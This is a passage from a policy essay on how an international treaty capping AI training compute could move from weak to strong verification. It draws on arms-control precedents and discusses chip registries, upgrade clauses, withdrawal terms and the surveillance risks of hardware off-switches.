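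Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026). At the end of September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that is far short of agreeing on limits or inspections.

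In six years, the two countries went from inspecting each other's bases to relying on satellites and spies, roughly as they had in 1972.

### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The standard agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, covered only facilities that the state declared. Baker reports two expert explanations for this gap: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and they thought most states would struggle to produce nuclear fuel on their own. Many governments also regarded short-notice visits as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty.

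After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to building a bomb in secret facilities while under IAEA inspection. Governments pushed for stronger rules, and in 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country.

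This upgrade came six years after the scandal and about 25 years after the first inspections. It is also optional. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted the Additional Protocol, but many have not, and Iran stopped applying it after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. If each state can decide whether to accept the next stage of verification, the states that most need watching can stay at the old one.

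Even under the new rules, the IAEA is slow to reach conclusions. In 2021, the protocol was in force in 132 countries with standard inspection agreements, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear activities. But Baker knows of no state that has built a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the protocol.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the five, ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after that, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

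In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, starting the next year. They still disagree on whether submitting these forms is required or only encouraged. Before 2021, no more than half of the members submitted them in any year. The numbers have been rising, especially among states that had never submitted one before, according to an August 2025 briefing described by CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the talks. The forms last changed in 2011, and only slightly, a speaker told a United Nations meeting in August 2025.

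Nobody at the Biological Weapons Convention has the job of analysing the declarations. *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance, because few states take part and others doubt that the declarations are complete and accurate. Nearly 40 years after the first submissions, they remain the convention's main source of regular information about compliance.

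Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add stronger verification. From 1995 they negotiated a binding protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. The group worked by consensus, so a single objection could stop it. According to a later report by CBW Events, the work could have continued without that rule, as several delegates wanted. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has expressed regret that the talks failed.

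The consensus rule still causes problems. In December 2025 the annual meeting could not adopt its programme of work and had to confine itself to procedure, according to the draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025). CBW Events noted that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported the Russian position.

A working group set up in 2022 is looking for ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, and a review conference must consider its work by 2027, according to a background document from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Compliance and verification are among the group's seven topics. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the group made the most progress on another topic, a body to review new science. Five days of negotiation remained after that session. When the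 group met again on 7 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The convention has had some value. CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. A ban can shape what states consider acceptable even if nobody checks compliance. But the convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, and the verifier in an AI agreement would worry most about a state like that.

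### The inspection that North Korea put off

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. They asked to see two waste sites that could show how much, but North Korea refused. The Agreed Framework, which North Korea signed with the United States on 21 October 1994, postponed resolving the dispute. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors and let inspectors confirm the freeze. In return it would receive fuel oil and two modern reactors that could less easily supply a weapons programme.

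North Korea would accept a full check of its past production only when "a significant portion" of the new reactors was complete. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

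The first stage kept the declared plutonium plants shut for eight years, but its weakness was that the next stage depended on a construction project that was running years late. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar flaw, since its data exchange could not begin until ratification. Both agreements delayed better evidence until after a political success that the evidence might have helped to bring about.

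### A strong right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, took the opposite approach and included strong verification from the start. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspectors must get some access to the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country, although the host can shield unrelated secrets.

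No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades since the treaty took effect. Inspectors have carried out routine inspections of declared sites and practised challenge inspections in exercises. But when chemical attacks were reported in Syria after it joined in 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent a fact-finding mission instead.

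The likely reasons are political. A government that makes a public accusation may have to reveal how it got its information. It also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the other side may retaliate with a request of its own. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but there is no way to measure how many. The longer it goes unused, the more the first request would probably look like a hostile act.

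### What came before each upgrade

| Case | First stage | Stronger stage | Gap | What preceded the change, or prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test cap | Distant seismometers, 1976 | On-site measurement, 1990 | 14 years | Cheating charges, Gorbachev, a joint trial, an unratified treaty |
| US–Soviet missiles | Satellites, 1972 | Inspectors, 1988 | 16 years | Gorbachev, a new treaty |
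| Nuclear safeguards | Inspection of declared sites, early 1970s | Access to other sites, 1997 | About 25 years | Discovery of Iraq's programme |
| Biological weapons | Yearly declarations, 1987 | Binding protocol | Never | US rejection in 2001, consensus rule |
| North Korea | Monitored freeze, 1994 | Full check of past production | Never | Late reactors, charge of secret enrichment |

Both US–Soviet upgrades came after the same change of leadership in Moscow, so they count as little more than one case.

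Scandal explains the Additional Protocol well, but it doesn't always lead to stronger verification. The exposure of the Soviet germ-weapons programme was at least as shocking as that of Iraq's secret nuclear facilities, yet the biological weapons talks that followed failed. Those talks required every negotiating country's consent, whereas the IAEA's board could approve a new model agreement without the consent of every member.

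New instruments mattered less than one might expect. Inspectors mostly counted missiles by eye, and earlier data exchange could have made seismometers nearly as good as CORRTEX at measuring the yield of nuclear tests. Biological weapons may be the exception, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and no detector can show which the owner intends.

The unratified test treaty gave both governments a finished text to return to when relations improved. By then it had been pending for more than a decade, so a pending treaty can help governments use an opportunity for agreement, but they still have to wait for one to arise.

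Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. This is encouraging for a staged agreement, but it leaves out weak systems that never led to strong ones, such as those for the Biological Weapons Convention and North Korea.

These five cases show that a weak first stage can be followed by a strong second one, but can also last for decades. They can't show how likely an upgrade is, because they are few and were picked for being well known. None of the three successful upgrades arrived on a schedule set at the beginning. But the original negotiators hardly tried to set one, so the cases are weak evidence about whether a firm timetable would work.

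### How chips differ from missiles and pathogens

A cap on training resembles the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests, because both limit the size of an event. Seismometers around the world can detect an explosion that large, so only its size was in dispute. A forbidden training run, however, could take place without other countries ever learning of it.

Compliance is easier to judge for missiles than for chips because missiles have few peaceful uses. If satellite images show more launchers than a treaty allows, the state has broken it. The test treaty's negotiators faced a problem more like the one with chips, since the Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for digging and mining. They avoided arguing about intent by applying the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual explosion, whatever its purpose. A compute cap could likewise cover every large training run.

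Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three further differences: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it advances much faster than nuclear weapons did. The first may matter least, because IAEA inspectors have worked in commercial nuclear plants for decades. Nuclear-weapon states also volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, to reassure other states that the rules would not disadvantage them.

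A trained AI model is more like a pathogen than a missile because, like a pathogen, it is easy to copy. But AI chips have to be manufactured, so verifiers can use their supply chain. The biological weapons negotiators had no such supply chain to work with, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample.

The most worrying difference is how fast AI develops. It took six years to strengthen the rules after the scandal over Iraq's programme, the shortest such delay among these cases. If the compute used for frontier training kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

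## Preventing a weak first stage from becoming permanent

A weak first stage stays in force unless the parties act to change it, and after a few years without incident, most of them have reasons not to.

### How a temporary stage settles in

Suppose the state in the worked case signs the treaty, registers its 1,000,000 chips and admits inspectors 18 times a year. After a year the inspectors have found no violations, and both governments call the agreement a success.

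The clean record is worth very little. If the state trained past the cap in a declared centre, those visits had only a 1.4% chance of coinciding with the 12-day run. Let *p* be the chance, as an observer judged it at the start, that the state would carry out such a run during the year, and *d* the chance that the checks would catch it. After a clean year, the chance that the run took place is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

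An observer who initially put the chance of a violation at 20% should still put it at 19.8% after a year of such visits with no violations found. If the checks caught 95% of violations, the same result would lower the estimate to 1.2%.

Ansari warns that proposals that ignore how an opponent would respond can create "a false sense of security" and so delay better alternatives. The warning is about hardware that attackers could defeat, but it applies at least as well to a register that nobody can check.

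Some parties also gain from loose checks, which protect the secrets every government has in its data centres and keep cheating possible for a government that may want to do it later. A lagging state that signed a cap might also see weak verification as its way to catch up. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

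The amendment rules then make the existing terms hard to change. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can veto amendments in the Executive Council, just as they can veto challenge visits. The head of the treaty's technical body can change some rules at once if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the Council's approval. That power covers the training thresholds, the size of cluster that states must register and the boundaries of banned research. It does not cover verification methods, so the draft has no fast way to improve them.

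Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule because it protects the treaty from being weakened under short-term pressure, but the rule makes strengthening the treaty equally hard. They note that governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Governments have instead adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty through review conferences and negotiated new treaties to deal with gaps in the Outer Space Treaty.

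Funding for better tools is also likely to shrink, since finance ministries have little reason to pay for a replacement while the treaty seems to work. Meanwhile, the inspectorate trains its staff in the existing methods, companies build data centres to suit them, and existing chips stay in use. Each year under one arrangement makes it more expensive to switch to another, which political scientists call path dependence.

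A first stage that stays the same also gets weaker. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of 243 over five years. At that rate, a model that took 12 days to train on 25,000 chips when the treaty was signed would, five years later, take the same time on about 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research partly to slow this trend. Without such restrictions, the same visits and satellite photographs would rule out less every year.

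### Start now, wait for the tools, or send inspectors at once

Ansari favors starting now, because waiting for the ideal treaty "would leave a dangerous gap" while AI is improving fastest. Early steps would also make later ones easier. If governments agreed now on standards for chip registries, on identity checks for customers who rent computing power, and on hardware security specifications, the institutions would already exist when better tools arrive.

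Estimates by Scher and colleagues offer some support for this. They think technicians could fit existing chips with secure add-ons in one to two years if somebody is already tracking the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments could lose the option to restrain AI if they lose track of the hardware. It recommends that they identify stockpiles now and encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them.

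The treaties on the ozone layer are the best precedent for starting with a weak agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research but set no binding limits on emissions, and the Montreal Protocol set limits two years later. But Finke argues that AI restrictions should be in force from the first day, because AI develops exponentially, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. An office that collects declarations may also never do more than that, as happened with biological weapons. A gradual start also gives states warning, and Scher and colleagues concede that registering chips in steps, starting with the largest clusters, might give states more opportunities to hide some.

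Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the verification tool "must exist before negotiations begin, not after". In their reading of past treaties, commitments have usually been credible because the parties negotiated the checks along with them. Bargaining incentives support their view. Before signing, a government that wants its rival capped has to accept inspection in return. Once the cap is in force, the government already has much of what it wanted and can refuse further inspection. Scher and Thiergart also think effective verification could help bring about an agreement.

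Waiting for stronger verification would take years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope for a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and estimate that custom verification chips will take six to ten years. If the compute used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in the first 36 months. Waiting wouldn't avoid a weak stage either, because their own design includes one. Early adopters would use network cards that sign reports about the traffic they carry, until auditors can install their own physical taps. They say only the taps would hold up against a well-resourced opponent. States that had already bought the network cards might well decide the cards were good enough.

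Scher and colleagues would rely on people instead of waiting for technology. Their draft requires continuous verification at every declared cluster from the start, so the parties would never get used to a looser stage. They argue that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

They also admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so one of their appendices sketches a slower path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and research on verification, move on to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiate limits while testing ways to check them. Only then would they adopt the full treaty. Even the best-known proposal for intrusive access includes a staged version,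 which suggests that getting this access in one step would be hard.

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that nobody yet knows:

- How soon dangerous models will arrive. If they are ten years away, governments can afford to wait for the tools. If they are one or two years away, visits and declarations are all there will be.
- How much a cheat gains before anyone notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. If a single secret run could bring a decisive advantage, an agreement that can only detect violations would be unstable, and even one weak year would be too long. If it brings a lead of a few months, a weak stage is tolerable.
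- Whether weak institutions grow into strong ones. The arms-control record has examples of both outcomes and is too small to give odds.
- Whether rivals would let inspectors stay in their data centres. No government has tried it.

Ansari disagrees less with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues than it seems, because they are discussing different commitments. Governments can start a chip registry immediately because, unlike a cap on training, it requires no proof about training. The sensible course is probably to start the registry now, fund tools for verifying training at the same time, and not treat the cap as verified until those tools work. The hard part is making sure that governments follow through once the registry is running.

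### Safeguards and how they could fail

Published proposals contain parts of a solution, but most were written to limit AI or to lift those limits, not to move an agreement from one stage of verification to the next. The table separates published material from inference.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Promise only what the stage can check | False reassurance | Inference, though the staged path of Scher and colleagues partly follows it |
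| Expiry date | Lost urgency | Published by Finke for limits on AI; applying it to weak checks is inference |
| Upgrade on a date or after a passed test | Veto over amendments | Inference |
| Joint trials and red-teaming | Disputes over whether a tool is ready | Joint testing published by Scher and colleagues; using the result as a trigger is inference |
| Research funding in the treaty | Fading budgets | Published by Scher and colleagues, without an amount |
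| Switching off chips that nobody can verify | Gains from loose checks, old chips | Published by Scher and colleagues |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is an example of matching a promise to the available checks. Scher and colleagues note that it left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. In the worked case, the first stage would require the state to register every chip and announce every large run, since visits and sales records can test the chip registration reasonably well. Each year, the verifier would report which violations it could not have detected, listing violations of the training cap first.

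The drawback is that the dangerous activity continues in the meantime. After the 1963 test ban, the nuclear powers kept testing underground. Governments may also see little point in a treaty that leaves out the activity they fear. They could include the cap from the start as a pledge, but officials would then have to keep saying publicly that nobody had verified it, and few would want to do that.

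An expiry date forces the parties to revisit the agreement. Finke proposes an agreement that runs for five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke rates fixed time limits high for precedent and ease of verification, but low for accuracy, because a date isn't tied to the actual level of risk. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last year preparing to race, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby.

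If the parties miss the date and the old verification checks continue by default, the expiry clause achieves nothing. If the whole treaty lapses instead, as New START did after its one permitted extension, a state that dislikes the limits only has to wait. An expiry clause puts pressure on both sides only if both would be worse off without a deal.

The same problem affects upgrades scheduled for a fixed date. Dates are easy to write into an agreement, and the US–China dialogue already has one. Its next exchange was due by November 2026, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But that date only requires people to meet, whereas the date for an upgrade may arrive before the technology is ready. Ansari argues against enacting rules that depend on immature mechanisms, because unenforceable mandates damage the regulator's credibility.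 The parties would probably postpone the upgrade instead, and they could do so repeatedly.

An upgrade triggered by a passed test follows the state of the technology more closely than one triggered by a date, but anyone who can delay the test can also delay the upgrade. Full inspection of North Korea, for instance, depended on progress in a reactor project that ran years late. Combining the two triggers works better. The agreement would set a deadline for the test, a pass would trigger the upgrade automatically, and a failure would bring a consequence that neither side wants.

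Joint trials would show whether a tool is ready, provided that the attackers really try to defeat it. But a state that finds a flaw can either report it, so that its rival can't exploit it, or keep it secret and exploit it. Attackers from third countries who are paid for each flaw they find have less reason to keep quiet. Even then, a pass shows only that these attackers couldn't defeat the tool with the time and money they had.

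The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the technical body responsible for research on better verification and obliges the parties to support it, but leaves the details to an annex. The Council decides how much each of its members pays, so governments that benefit from loose checks could underfund the research meant to replace them. A levy fixed in the treaty would be harder to cut. At $10 a year for each declared chip, the state in the worked case would pay $10 million a year, about 0.03% of what its chips cost. In three years that would cover the $30 million programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose for secure guard processors. Funding doesn't guarantee a result, though, and a laboratory that depends on the levy would have little incentive to finish the work.

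The strongest safeguard is the switch-off rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the technical body finds that current methods can't give enough assurance about how chips are being used, their owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. A parallel rule stops chip production at any factory where tracking isn't feasible. Chip owners normally lose nothing when verification is weak, but under the switch-off rule they lose the use of their hardware, which gives them a strong reason to want better verification tools.

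The rule still has serious weaknesses. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could block the order to switch off its own chips. The rule also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient assurance". Switching off whole data centres would interrupt hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users, so officials would be tempted to declare the existing checks sufficient. The rule might then speed up the false reassurance it is meant to prevent. It also makes a hidden site more attractive, because chips at an undiscovered site would stay on.

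### An upgrade clause for the worked case

Suppose the treaty is in its second stage, with a register and visits, and the next step is to install taps, power meters and computers for rerunning workloads in all 40 centres. The following clause would bind the state and its rival equally. It is an inference from the proposals above, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. Deadline. The test begins no later than 24 months after the treaty enters into force, whether or not anyone thinks the equipment is ready.
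2. Testers. A laboratory in a third country runs the trial in four halls of 1,000 chips each. Three teams attack the equipment: one from each rival and one from countries outside the treaty. Each team designs 31 violations, including disguised ones such as a large run split into three.
3. Trial. There are 392 one-day trials, of which 93 contain a violation and 299 contain only honest work. The people operating the equipment don't know which are which. With four halls, this takes 98 days.
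4. Passing result. The equipment must catch at least 92 of the 93 violations and raise no alarm on the honest days. No team may extract a secret file that the organisers have planted in the monitored machines.
5. After a pass. Installation starts within 30 days, at one centre a week. No further vote takes place, and only a joint decision by both states can stop it.
6. After a failure. The laboratory repeats the trial six months later, with resident inspectors in all 40 centres in the meantime. After a second failure, each state switches off a tenth of its declared centres every six months until some equipment passes.
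7. Refusal. If a state won't take part in the trial or keeps technicians out of a centre, the refusal counts as a violation after 30 days. The chips in that centre go off, inspectors recount all the state's chips, and the other state may suspend its own obligations.

The numbers in the fourth step come from the sampling formula for visits. If the equipment caught only 95% of violations, it would have a 5% chance of missing at most one of 93 violations, so a pass is good evidence that it catches more than 95%. Similarly, 299 days without an alarm are good evidence that it gives a false alarm on fewer than 1% of days. Across 40 centres that could still mean up to 146 false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a recheck before anyone makes an accusation.

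The test often fails good equipment. A system that catches 99% of violations and gives one false alarm in 1,000 days would pass only 56% of the time. The second attempt raises that to 81%. It also raises the chance of passing to nearly 10% for equipment that catches exactly 95% of violations, so the number of attempts has to stay small.

The fifth step borrows a rule from the World Trade Organization, where dispute rulings take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. Under this rule, a state that prefers loose checks would need its rival's consent to keep them and could not block stricter ones on its own.

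The recount in the last step follows nuclear practice. Baker and colleagues mention that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by redoing a nuclear plant's inventory from scratch, which is slow and expensive. For chips, the delay and expense would be partly intended, since a state that refused a test could not expect to carry on as before.

If everything went well, the weak stage would last a little over three years: 24 months to the test, 98 days of trials, up to 30 days of preparation and 40 weeks of installation. The clause limits how long the state can exploit weak checks, but it doesn't help detect a 12-day run before the equipment arrives.

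A state can also leave the treaty. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it, so that signatories could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. (Of 86 agreements in a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.) But four months is also long enough to train a model ten times over the cap in one declared centre. A state that disliked the upgrade could give notice on the day the equipment passed and leave before technicians reached half its centres.

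Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A great power that had decided to leave seems unlikely to do this willingly, so enforcing the clause would depend on how the other side responded. Goldstein and Salib think the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage China to accept a mutual deal. The United States could also use threats to press for a later move to stronger verification, though China could do the same.

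### When strong verification is the danger

Stronger checks, which we have so far assumed are better, can also last too long or be used for purposes the parties never agreed to. Gomes warns that governments could use hardware controls to conduct surveillance, suppress competitors or deny computing power to people they dislike. A system built to measure training runs might gradually be used for other purposes, since the readings would already be available.

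Ansari's main concern is coercion, because remote off-switches would concentrate control in the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. The IAEA, by contrast, can inspect a reactor with the host's consent but can't shut it down remotely. Buyers who fear a foreign off-switch have a reason to make their own chips, and a game-theoretic study that Ansari cites found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's industry. The controls would then weaken the concentrated supply chain that the early stages depend on.

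Within a country, a chip registry could help an oppressive government find and punish independent developers, and expensive compliance rules could protect the largest AI companies from smaller ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, and suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as protection. They argue that uncontrolled development is worse, because it could leave superintelligent AI in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but less so for those who think the danger is smaller or further off, because they would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

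The risk depends very much on the equipment. An engineer can disconnect a network tap in an afternoon, but the scattered security circuits proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would stay in the chip until it was scrapped. Each approval would also require the chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data, and the paper acknowledges that owners of isolated data centres may worry that other data could leave with it. *The Closing Window* goes beyond monitoring and proposes that new chips work only if they can prove their location, so a fault or a political dispute could stop machines whose owners had broken no rule.

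The same paper on off-switches suggests that using a chip could require approval from several independent parties. The voting rule matters more than the cryptography. If the United States and China both have to approve, either can shut down the other's data centres by doing nothing. If one approval is enough, each can approve its own chips and the control is worthless. With a neutral third party and a two-out-of-three rule, neither rival can shut down the other or exempt itself on its own. But the third party then has the casting vote over a large part of the world's computing power, so both rivals would try very hard to influence it.

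Speed makes the dilemma worse. The paper on security applications argues that near-real-time checks would stabilise an agreement, since a cheater would have only hours to complete the decisive step. But if a system can react within hours, somebody could also misuse it within hours, during a crisis that has nothing to do with AI.

Scher and colleagues list mutual kill switches as an option but leave them out of their draft, which keeps to what they call minimal deterrence. A cautious treaty would probably do the same, using equipment that measures and reports, preferring devices that technicians can remove, and having people carry out any switch-off on site. If the parties do want licensed chips, they have to decide before the chips are made what will happen when the treaty ends and the licences stop, because designers must build that choice in. Letting the chips run freely at that point would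 reward a state for leaving, but having them shut down would make every owner dependent on a foreign government's approval for as long as the hardware lasts.
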